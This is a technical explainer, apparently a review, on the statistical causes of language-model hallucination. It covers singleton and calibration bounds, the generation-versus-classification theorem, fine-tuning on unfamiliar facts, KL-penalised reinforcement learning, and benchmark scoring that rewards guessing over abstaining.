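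Many facts lie between these extremes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever make a discovery, because true unseen statements are indistinguishable from the far more numerous false ones. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements whose chance of being true lies between two limits, a and b. When the model produces statements from this frontier, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between

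$$\frac{a}{1-a} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{b}{1-b}$$

At a probability of one half, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and at 0.1 it makes one for every nine. Suppose a calibrated model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, half of it to frontier statements that are true half of the time. The hallucination rate is then about 15%. Guessable facts can therefore lower the rate well below the missing mass, but the model still hallucinates unless its guesses are nearly certain.

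Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on two tasks. In the first, they trained the models on a November 2024 copy of a materials database and asked them to find formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the second, the models had to predict a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a desired pattern of activity in three cell types. In both tasks, models made more discoveries as the share of singletons in the training set rose. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same 2024 copy, both discoveries and hallucinations increased.

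The increase also occurred when every training set covered the same 5,000 combinations of chemical elements, so it wasn't simply an effect of more varied training data. It disappeared when the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times. This repetition made calibration worse at high singleton rates.

These experiments test the theorem only loosely. A singleton here was a combination of elements that occurred once, not an individual fact. The researchers also chose the singleton rate of each training set and used the same later test materials for all of them, so the rate did not estimate the missing mass of the test questions the way it would in an independent sample.

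### Truth as membership in the source

The materials experiment also counted a suggestion as wrong if it differed from the recorded formula, even though another material might have had the required properties. The theorems define truth similarly. Das and Srivastava write that a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates in this framework if and only if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Even a true statement can therefore count as a hallucination, such as an accurate account of a lunch that nobody wrote about.

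For arbitrary facts, this matters less than regularity. Kalai and Vempala say one could define the true claims separately from the source without changing their results. The argument needs only that true claims are rare among the unseen ones and that the training data don't help identify which ones are true.

Outside that setting, the definition can make new sentences look more suspect than they are. Das and Srivastava tried to test a looser notion of truth with 2,350 customer reviews. They trained models to predict each word from the previous one to six words, then had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of new texts closely matched the share the judges rejected. But the judges' test mainly measures coherence. A fluent review of a meal that never took place would pass, even though it would be a hallucination in the usual sense. The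 gibberish that failed would not be a hallucination in that sense.

### Invented references

The singleton bound does little to explain why models cite books and papers that do not exist, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Published works usually appear in many places, such as the author's website, library indexes and other papers. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few singletons among these works, except for very recent ones, and see no statistical reason why a model must invent references.

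Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the false references combined real authors with fictitious titles.

Language models can get bibliographic details wrong even for works that appear many times in their training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. The prompt included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure. Nineteen of the papers were complete fabrications. Among the other 81, the match between the generated and real details rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The details became almost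 exact only above about 1,000 citations. A paper with 200 citations almost certainly appears more than once in the training data, so missing data alone cannot account for errors in its authors or journal.

Limited storage is a more likely explanation, and both Kalai and Vempala and the later paper by Kalai and colleagues suggest it. Guo and Li had shown that a model with too little memory must accept some falsehoods if it accepts every fact. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend this to a model that recognises only a share a of the facts. If the model's confidence scores contain at most R nats of information per fact, and true claims are extremely rare, the share f of false claims that it accepts satisfies

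$$f \ge \exp\left(-\frac{R+h(a)}{a}\right), \qquad h(a) = -a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

With three nats of memory per fact, a model that recognises every fact accepts at least 5% of false claims. If the model can miss a tenth of the facts, this minimum falls to 2.5%. These errors occur even though every fact was in the training data. Xu and colleagues also show that general rules compete with arbitrary facts for the same limited memory, so learning the rules well does not ensure that a model gets the facts right.

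*The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors on facts that the training data did not cover from errors on facts that the model saw but stored poorly. If a question has K equally likely answers, perfect recall requires log₂ K bits per fact, or about 8.5 bits for a birthday. In the paper's experiments, adding unrelated facts to a module of fixed size increased errors on facts that had been in training, and a larger module could store more facts before these errors increased. The module could also store more facts when they followed a pattern. Answers about unseen people or things stayed close to chance.

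Repetition and model size also affect how accurately models cite real publications. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system checked 8,913 references against scholarly databases. Accuracy rose with the number of publications on the topic. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, a formula using only model size and the number of publications explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within model families, it explained 74–94%.

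This doesn't completely isolate storage, since a topic with more publications also has more distinct papers to store, and larger models may differ in other ways. The prompt asked for exactly ten references with no commentary, which left little room for a response such as "I know only three." But the singleton rate doesn't easily explain the effect of model size, because it would be the same for a small and a large model trained on the same text.

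## Why generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

The singleton bound covers only facts that are missing from the training data, so it can't explain errors such as a miscounted letter. Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general theorem that also applies to such errors. The theorem compares writing a text with the simpler task of deciding whether a finished text is valid.

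### The "Is it valid?" task

The plausible texts again divide into a valid set V and an error set E, and the source p contains no errors. Half of the test examples come from p, so they are valid. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely. Kalai and colleagues give "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as valid examples, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as errors.

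Any language model can act as a classifier for this task without further training. Software runs the text through the network, multiplies the next-token probabilities to get q(x), and accepts the text as valid if

$$q(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

With a million plausible errors, the threshold is one in a million. Let m be the share of test examples that this classifier gets wrong. Flipping a coin would give an m of 1/2. The theorem is that for any model and any error-free source,

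$$q(E) \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The second term is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous texts, which is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The third is the calibration gap δ, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to texts above the threshold. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. If both terms are negligible, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when classifying.

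### The proof

Call the texts above the threshold T and the rest B. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake: it accepts errors that are in T and rejects valid texts that are in B. Each half of the test has a weight of 1/2, so

$$2m = \frac{|T\cap E|}{|E|} + p(B)$$

The first term is the share of all errors that the classifier accepts, and the second is the share of the source's text that it rejects.

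Every error in T has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model. The model's total probability on these errors is therefore at least their number divided by |E|:

$$q(T\cap E) \;\ge\; \frac{|T\cap E|}{|E|}$$

The threshold is 1/|E| and the test errors are uniformly random so that each accepted error adds at least as much to the model's error mass as it adds to 2m.

Below the threshold, the model's total probability q(B) differs from p(B) by exactly δ, because the totals for T and B sum to one under both distributions. Some of q(B) may fall on valid texts, but there are at most |V| of these, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors, so

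$$q(B\cap E) \;\ge\; p(B) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem. The proof does not involve neural networks, tokens or the training method. It also works if one adds a set of nonsense texts that count as errors when the model outputs them but never appear in the test.

For questions, the random errors are wrong answers to the same questions that appear in the source. The threshold becomes one divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by that smallest number.

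### Birthdays, abstention and recitation

Suppose the source always gives a person's correct birthday, and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below it, and the classifier therefore rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid examples, so m is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, which makes δ zero. The bound is

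$$2\times\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 1-\tfrac{1}{364} \approx 0.99725$$

The true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726.

If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the ratio doubles to 2/364 and the bound falls to 0.995. The table below uses this version and averages over many people. The source still always gives the date.

| Model | 2m | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
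| Knows no birthdays, spreads evenly over 365 dates | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Knows none, spreads evenly over 73 random dates | 1 | 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.997 |
| Knows none, always gives one random date per person | 1 | 0.997 | None | 0.997 |
| Knows 80%, spreads evenly over 365 dates for the rest | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| Always abstains | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Knows every birthday | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

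In the first three rows, the classifier is wrong half of the time however the model divides its probability. When the model favours 73 dates, the classifier accepts a fifth of the wrong dates and rejects four-fifths of the right ones, so the two error rates still add up to 2m = 1. The model's δ is large, which weakens the bound, but the model makes just as many errors. This agrees with Das and Srivastava's result that a model can't avoid hallucinating merely by being miscalibrated. Greedy decoding turns the model in the first row into the one in the third. The theorem then gives no lower bound, although the answers are no better.

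In a talk on the paper, Vempala points out that a model which can't distinguish valid from invalid text doesn't have to hallucinate, because it could always say "I don't know". The rough version of the theorem he begins with omits this exception. A model that always abstains rejects every true birthday when used as a classifier, so it classifies poorly, but it generates no errors. The theorem allows this because δ is 1. All the model's probability is on a phrase that is above the threshold and that the source never uses in that context.

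The theorem is also consistent with the earlier model that only recites its training documents. Suppose the missing mass is again 0.2 and there are more plausible falsehoods than training documents. Every training document is then above the threshold and everything else is below it, so the classifier accepts no errors but rejects the unseen 20% of the source. Both 2m and δ equal the missing mass of 0.2, so they cancel and the bound is below zero.

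The model that knows every birthday can seem like a counterexample, since it is perfectly calibrated and never wrong. But it is also a perfect classifier. More generally, if a model has no errors and a δ of zero, the theorem requires

$$m \le \frac{|V|}{2|E|}$$

which is about 0.3% for birthdays. The same is true of a model that exactly matches an error-free source. It avoids hallucination only because its probabilities separate nearly all valid text from random errors, and Kalai and colleagues reply that learning to match the source exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

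### When the model cannot represent the rule

The theorem alone doesn't show that any model hallucinates. That also requires a reason why m must be large. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples, offers several, one of which is that birthdays follow no pattern. By the same reasoning, spelling should cause few errors, because it follows regular patterns that a good classifier can learn.

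A second reason is that the model may be unable to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right continuation is "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases. If it gives "her mind" probability p and "his mind" probability 1 − p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p on the first prompt and p on the second. Its average error rate is 1/2 for any p, so more training data would not help.

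The general theorem is no use here, because each prompt has one right and one wrong answer, so the ratio term is 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for questions with exactly one right answer and at least C options. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's parameters, with any threshold, can achieve. Then

$$q(E) \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

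The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so an answer with probability q is accepted with probability q. Averaged over thresholds, the classifier rejects the right answer as often as the model gives a wrong one. It accepts a random wrong answer at most 1/(C − 1) times as often as that. The average misclassification rate is therefore at most

$$\frac12\,q(E)\left(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\right)$$

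At least one threshold does no worse than the average, and rearranging gives the result. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2, which is exactly the true error rate. The bound has no δ term because a model that must choose one of the options cannot abstain.

A model could get "her" right by looking back eight words to "She". But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 4 × 10³⁷ eight-word contexts, so if the model relied on counting, its training data would almost never contain the context it needed. A neural network can learn a rule that applies across contexts.

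In a more current example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK although the word was in the prompt. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters are not directly available. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably by first spelling the word. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 erred because it was poorly suited to the task, since it had the information needed to answer.

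A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Paper close reading: why language models hallucinate*, repeated the letter-counting and birthday questions with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 counted the Ds correctly without extended reasoning, while DeepSeek's default model answered 3 without reasoning and 1 with it. Even with reasoning, DeepSeek still invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, in one case after eight paragraphs, but it answered that it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. These were quick checks, but they fit the distinction between errors that occur because a model is poorly suited to a task and errors about facts it never learned.

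### Hard computations, unfamiliar prompts and false data

A question can have a definite answer that follows from the prompt and still be too hard to compute. Suppose each prompt contains an encrypted message and asks for the original, which is equally likely to be any of a million messages. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program without the key can distinguish a correct decryption from a random wrong one much better than by guessing. The threshold classifier needs little more computation than the model, so it can't do so either. If m is at least 0.495, then counting "I don't know" as valid gives

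$$q(E) \;\ge\; 0.99 - \frac{2}{999{,}999} - \delta$$

If the source always answers, an efficient, well-calibrated model must therefore give wrong decryptions about 99% of the time, even after training on a huge number of correctly decrypted messages.

Kalai and colleagues treat the other two causes informally. One is prompts that differ from the training data. In their example, some models may fail to answer correctly which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, because the question is unlike most of their training text. The theorem assumes that training and use have the same distribution of prompts, so it provides no estimate of the size of this effect. The other cause is false training data, which the theorem excludes by assumption. A model that fits such data well will reproduce some of the falsehoods, as with "Sydney" in the Australian example, and Kalai and colleagues expect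 this to raise the error rate above their bound.

### Does the theorem restate its assumptions?

In the LessWrong close reading, the author worries that the reduction is trivial, since adding a threshold turns any model that assigns probabilities to sentences into a classifier. The author had read only the abstract and introduction but guessed the method correctly. The author also doubts that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations.

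For unseen birthdays, the objection has some force. If a model gives a date for a person it knows nothing about, the date is wrong 364 times in 365. Showing this doesn't require a classifier, and Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof did not use one. How often the model gives a date at all is less obvious. That depends on δ, because fitting the source makes a model answer about as often as the writers did, even though the writers knew the dates. The important step for birthdays is therefore the calibration argument, and the comparison with classification is mostly a convenient way to organise the proof.

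The comparison is more useful for the other causes. It connects trigram grammar, letter counting and encryption, which would otherwise look like unrelated problems, because any proof that a type of classifier must fail also gives a lower bound on errors in generated text. But nobody has calculated m for a large language model on ordinary text, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what kinds of errors to expect than for predicting how many there will be.

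The close reading also suggests that the paper may confuse three sources of classification error: the reward model used in post-training, the limits of what the network can represent, and unpredictable facts. The full paper treats the last two separately. Reward models are not part of this theorem, which concerns how well the language model fits its source.

In one of the post's examples, a model gives the solutions of a quadratic equation as 1 ± √2 when they are −1 ± √2. The author points out that this algebra mistake is a failure of reasoning rather than a guess made under uncertainty. The theorem can still cover such mistakes, because E can be any set of errors.

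### Random errors are easy to reject

Random errors can be much easier to recognise than the errors people and models make. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that "Banana" is far easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) measures how convincing invented errors in computer code are. Three AI judges assess each completion without being told that it may be wrong, and its "fool rate" is the share of judges who accept it. Some errors, such as a call to a function named doFakeStuff, are obvious, while others are subtle enough to deceive a strong judge.

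Easy test errors make m smaller, which weakens the lower bound but doesn't invalidate it. Suppose there are a million plausible errors, and a model puts 30% of its probability on one popular misconception and divides the rest among valid texts in the right proportions. If all the source's texts remain above the threshold, the classifier's only mistake is accepting the misconception. A random test error is that misconception one time in a million, so m is 0.0000005. The model and the source each put all their probability on texts above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives no useful bound, although the model is wrong 30% of the time. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that better calibration alone would not fix errors that come from an incorrect internal model of the world, at least if calibration means a small δ.

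The inequality can fail if realistic errors replace the random ones. Suppose the error half of the test always used the same popular misconception, and a model that otherwise matched the source gave it a probability of two in a million. The classifier would accept it every time, so m would be at least 1/2, but the model would output it only twice in a million texts, making the inequality false. The proof needs errors spread thinly enough that the model gives each accepted one at least the probability it has in the error half of the test.

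The objection hardly matters for birthdays, because a random wrong date is as plausible as any other, and in the version with questions, the plausible answers would not include "Banana". The bound is least informative about misconceptions, where a few wrong answers are much more plausible than the rest.

### How much calibration the theorem needs

Because δ is a weak measure of calibration, the theorem applies to more models than it would if the proof required calibration at every level of confidence.

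It is harder to show that δ is small for real models at the theorem's threshold. The calibration measurements described earlier mostly concern multiple-choice questions or a model's most common short answer. Measuring δ requires knowing |E|, which is 364 for a birthday, but nobody can count the plausible false biographies of a person. At 2 nats per token, a typical 500-token text has a probability of about e^(−1000), so it is above the threshold only if there are more than e^1000 plausible false texts. That number depends on where one draws the line between plausible and implausible. For long texts, the claim that δ is small therefore rests mainly on the argument that training would find an easy rescaling.

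Long texts also make the error rate harder to interpret. E includes both a biography with one false date and a biography in which every sentence is false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination in such cases. They also assume that the prompt and response are enough to judge whether an answer is correct. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones may be wrong even though nothing in the prompt shows it.

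### Recognising answers without being able to produce them

The theorem shows that a calibrated model whose classifier is poor must also generate errors. The reverse doesn't follow in general, but if the classifier makes no mistakes, every error is below the threshold and all of the source's text is above it, so the error mass is at most δ.

In practice, models can often recognise facts they can't produce. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The training text contained ten paraphrases of each fact but no questions. All eight models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could reliably give the right answer. This gap did not show up in the training loss. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while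 their ability to recognise them declined more gradually.

Models can also be better at generating correct answers than at recognising which ones are correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer throughout the training text, the models learned to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes to both. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about classifying answers by thresholding their probability, not by asking the model for a verdict. A threshold could reject the old answer, since the models hardly ever produced it.

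*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can fail to generate correct responses even when a classifier using its own probabilities can recognise them. The classifier compares the probability of a response before and after training. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from one in a billion to two in a billion and makes wrong solutions less likely, the classifier identifies the correct one, but the model will still almost never write it. In an experiment, a small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, but generated no correct ones. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found a similar gap on hard questions with known answers. As models became more capable, their accuracy at checking answers rose faster than their accuracy at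 producing them.

In a different mathematical setting, recognising valid text appears to be harder than generating it. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that receives a growing list of correct statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces anything incorrect. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the full set of correct statements, which is impossible for most collections of possible sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that generating new correct statements is possible for every countable collection of infinite sets.

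For example, suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and nobody knows which number might be missing. A generator that keeps outputting larger numbers makes at most one mistake. Now suppose a model can output every whole number. To decide whether it hallucinates, a detector must determine whether a number is missing from the correct statements. It can't do this from any finite list of correct numbers, because a number that hasn't appeared yet may still appear later.

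The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. The generator in this example can omit most of the correct numbers and output the rest in any proportions, while Kalai and colleagues' bound is useful only for models that roughly match their source. The "Is it valid?" task also includes labelled errors, which pretraining on true text does not provide. When Karbasi and colleagues add labelled errors to their detector's input, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, because a missing number eventually appears labelled as wrong.

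## What training after pretraining changes

Post-training can make a model differ from its pretraining source in which questions it answers and which it abstains from. The outcome depends on the example answers developers use in supervised fine-tuning and the score they use in reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model hasn't learned

Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining, but the training data is a set of example answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes fine-tuning as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of that set to the model.

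The people or stronger models that write those answers often use facts the base model never learned. Suppose that, when asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday, a base model puts half of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other half evenly over 365 dates. Its loss on an example that gives the right date is ln 730, or 6.6 nats. Memorising the date would remove nearly all of this loss. Moving the probability from "I don't know" to the dates reduces the loss by only 0.7 nats, but it does so for every unfamiliar name at once. This change makes the model more likely to state birthdays without teaching it any.

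Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuned models fall back on a "blind guess" when a question is unfamiliar. They define this as the response distribution with the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were spread evenly from A to D for familiar training questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached that same half-and-half split. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly, the predictions approached a quarter for each letter.

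One experiment varied the training answers to trivia questions. A model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, whose unfamiliar examples all had the answer "I don't know", abstained more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but on random questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Adding abstentions to the data therefore helps only if they coincide with gaps in the model's knowledge. Those gaps differ between base models, so example answers that suit one model can train another to guess.

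Unfamiliar examples can also damage facts the model had already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with ten different prompts. They took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on test questions, in per cent, roughly followed a straight line:

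$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model had learned.

The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. Models did best on separate development questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when they usually had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. At that point, the model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about the best-known facts. After 50 passes, when it had learned its whole training set, it answered 55.8% of them correctly. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Training on only the best-known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, lower than the 43.6% from training on facts that the base model got right under some prompts but not others.

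Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

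Kaplan and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between similar names. After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb42, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million of them. If fine-tuning had only taught the model a habit of answering, the type of name should not have mattered. This does not refute the blind-guess account, because Kang and colleagues studied questions the base model could not answer, while Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it could.

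Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points by adding a second term to the training loss, the KL divergence from an earlier snapshot of the model to the model in training. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. They also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Standard training lowered its accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, so realistic data seems to do less harm than the data in the controlled experiments. With the extra term, accuracy rose 3.1 points above its starting level.

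Another approach is to edit the example answers to remove claims the base model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,468 crowdsourced examples in *Stick to What You Know*. They asked the base version of Qwen3-4B five questions about each factual claim, and deleted the claim if the model could not recall it consistently. They deleted about a fifth of the claims.

They then asked for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, up from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. However, the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The number of unsupported claims fell by more, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Almost all the refusals were for people the ordinary fine-tuned model had hallucinated about.

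### Replacing the source with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function r gives each a number, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. If reward were all that counted, the best model would always produce the single response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, q₀:

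$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$$

The larger β is, the more reward the model must gain to justify a given divergence. The distribution that maximises J is the original one, reweighted by the reward:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute q* into the divergence between q and q*:

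$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] + \beta\log Z = \beta\log Z - J(q)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. By Gibbs' inequality, the left side is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. Since Z does not depend on q, J is highest at q*.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore still fits the model to a distribution, but it uses the reverse divergence, and the reward determines the target. The reverse divergence is impractical in pretraining because nobody can compute p(x). In reinforcement learning, developers can use the original model and the reward to compute the target probability of any response, up to the constant Z.

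Take again the base model that, for any birthday it hasn't learned, puts 5% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates. The developers train it on many such people, and it has no information that would help it pick the right date for a new one. What matters for new people is then each response's average reward. If a right date earns 1 point and everything else earns zero, every date averages 1/365 and "I don't know" averages zero. If a wrong date also costs 1 point, every date averages about −0.995. The formula gives these results:

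| Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" | β | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The lower bounds on pretraining errors are uninformative in the last row. Kalai and colleagues' inequality between generating and classifying still holds. Cross-entropy training keeps the calibration gap δ small, but this reward raises it to 0.949, because the model abstains 99.9% of the time and the source only 5%. The classifier rejects every true date, so 2m is 0.95. Subtracting δ and the ratio 2/364 leaves a bound below zero.

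Kang and colleagues tested two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, models increasingly guessed at random if abstaining also lost them 3 points, and increasingly abstained if it lost them nothing.

Many developers use a training method called GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose three of four responses are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". If only right answers earn a reward, all four get zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average is then −0.75, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more probable.

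If all the responses in a group are wrong, or all abstain, their rewards are equal and the model again learns nothing from them. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with fixed rewards of this kind can collapse into producing such groups, after which learning stops.

A reward also has to detect falsehoods to discourage them. For long answers, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to judge responses. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also make blind guesses. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were true, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as true. In experiments on biographies and on book and film plots, rewards that were too high did more harm than rewards that were too low.

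### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, a right answer scores 1 point, and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer also scores 0, guessing averages 0.3 points. If a wrong answer scores −1, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model should abstain.

For an answer with probability a of being right and a penalty of L points for an error, guessing pays when

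$$a - L(1-a) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold t of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error.

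Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so even a birthday guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this affects how models are built, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and finished models. They examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with issues such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

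Accuracy alone can mislead when models abstain at different rates. On SimpleQA's difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and didn't answer the rest. The older model had higher accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction, so its lower accuracy earlier was due to abstention rather than less knowledge.

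### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt states how errors and abstentions are scored. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models of the time to test whether stating the scoring changes which methods look worthwhile. They used a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

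Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it. L is the penalty for an error, so the score at L = 0 is accuracy.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
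| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. When the prompt did not state the rule, the check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

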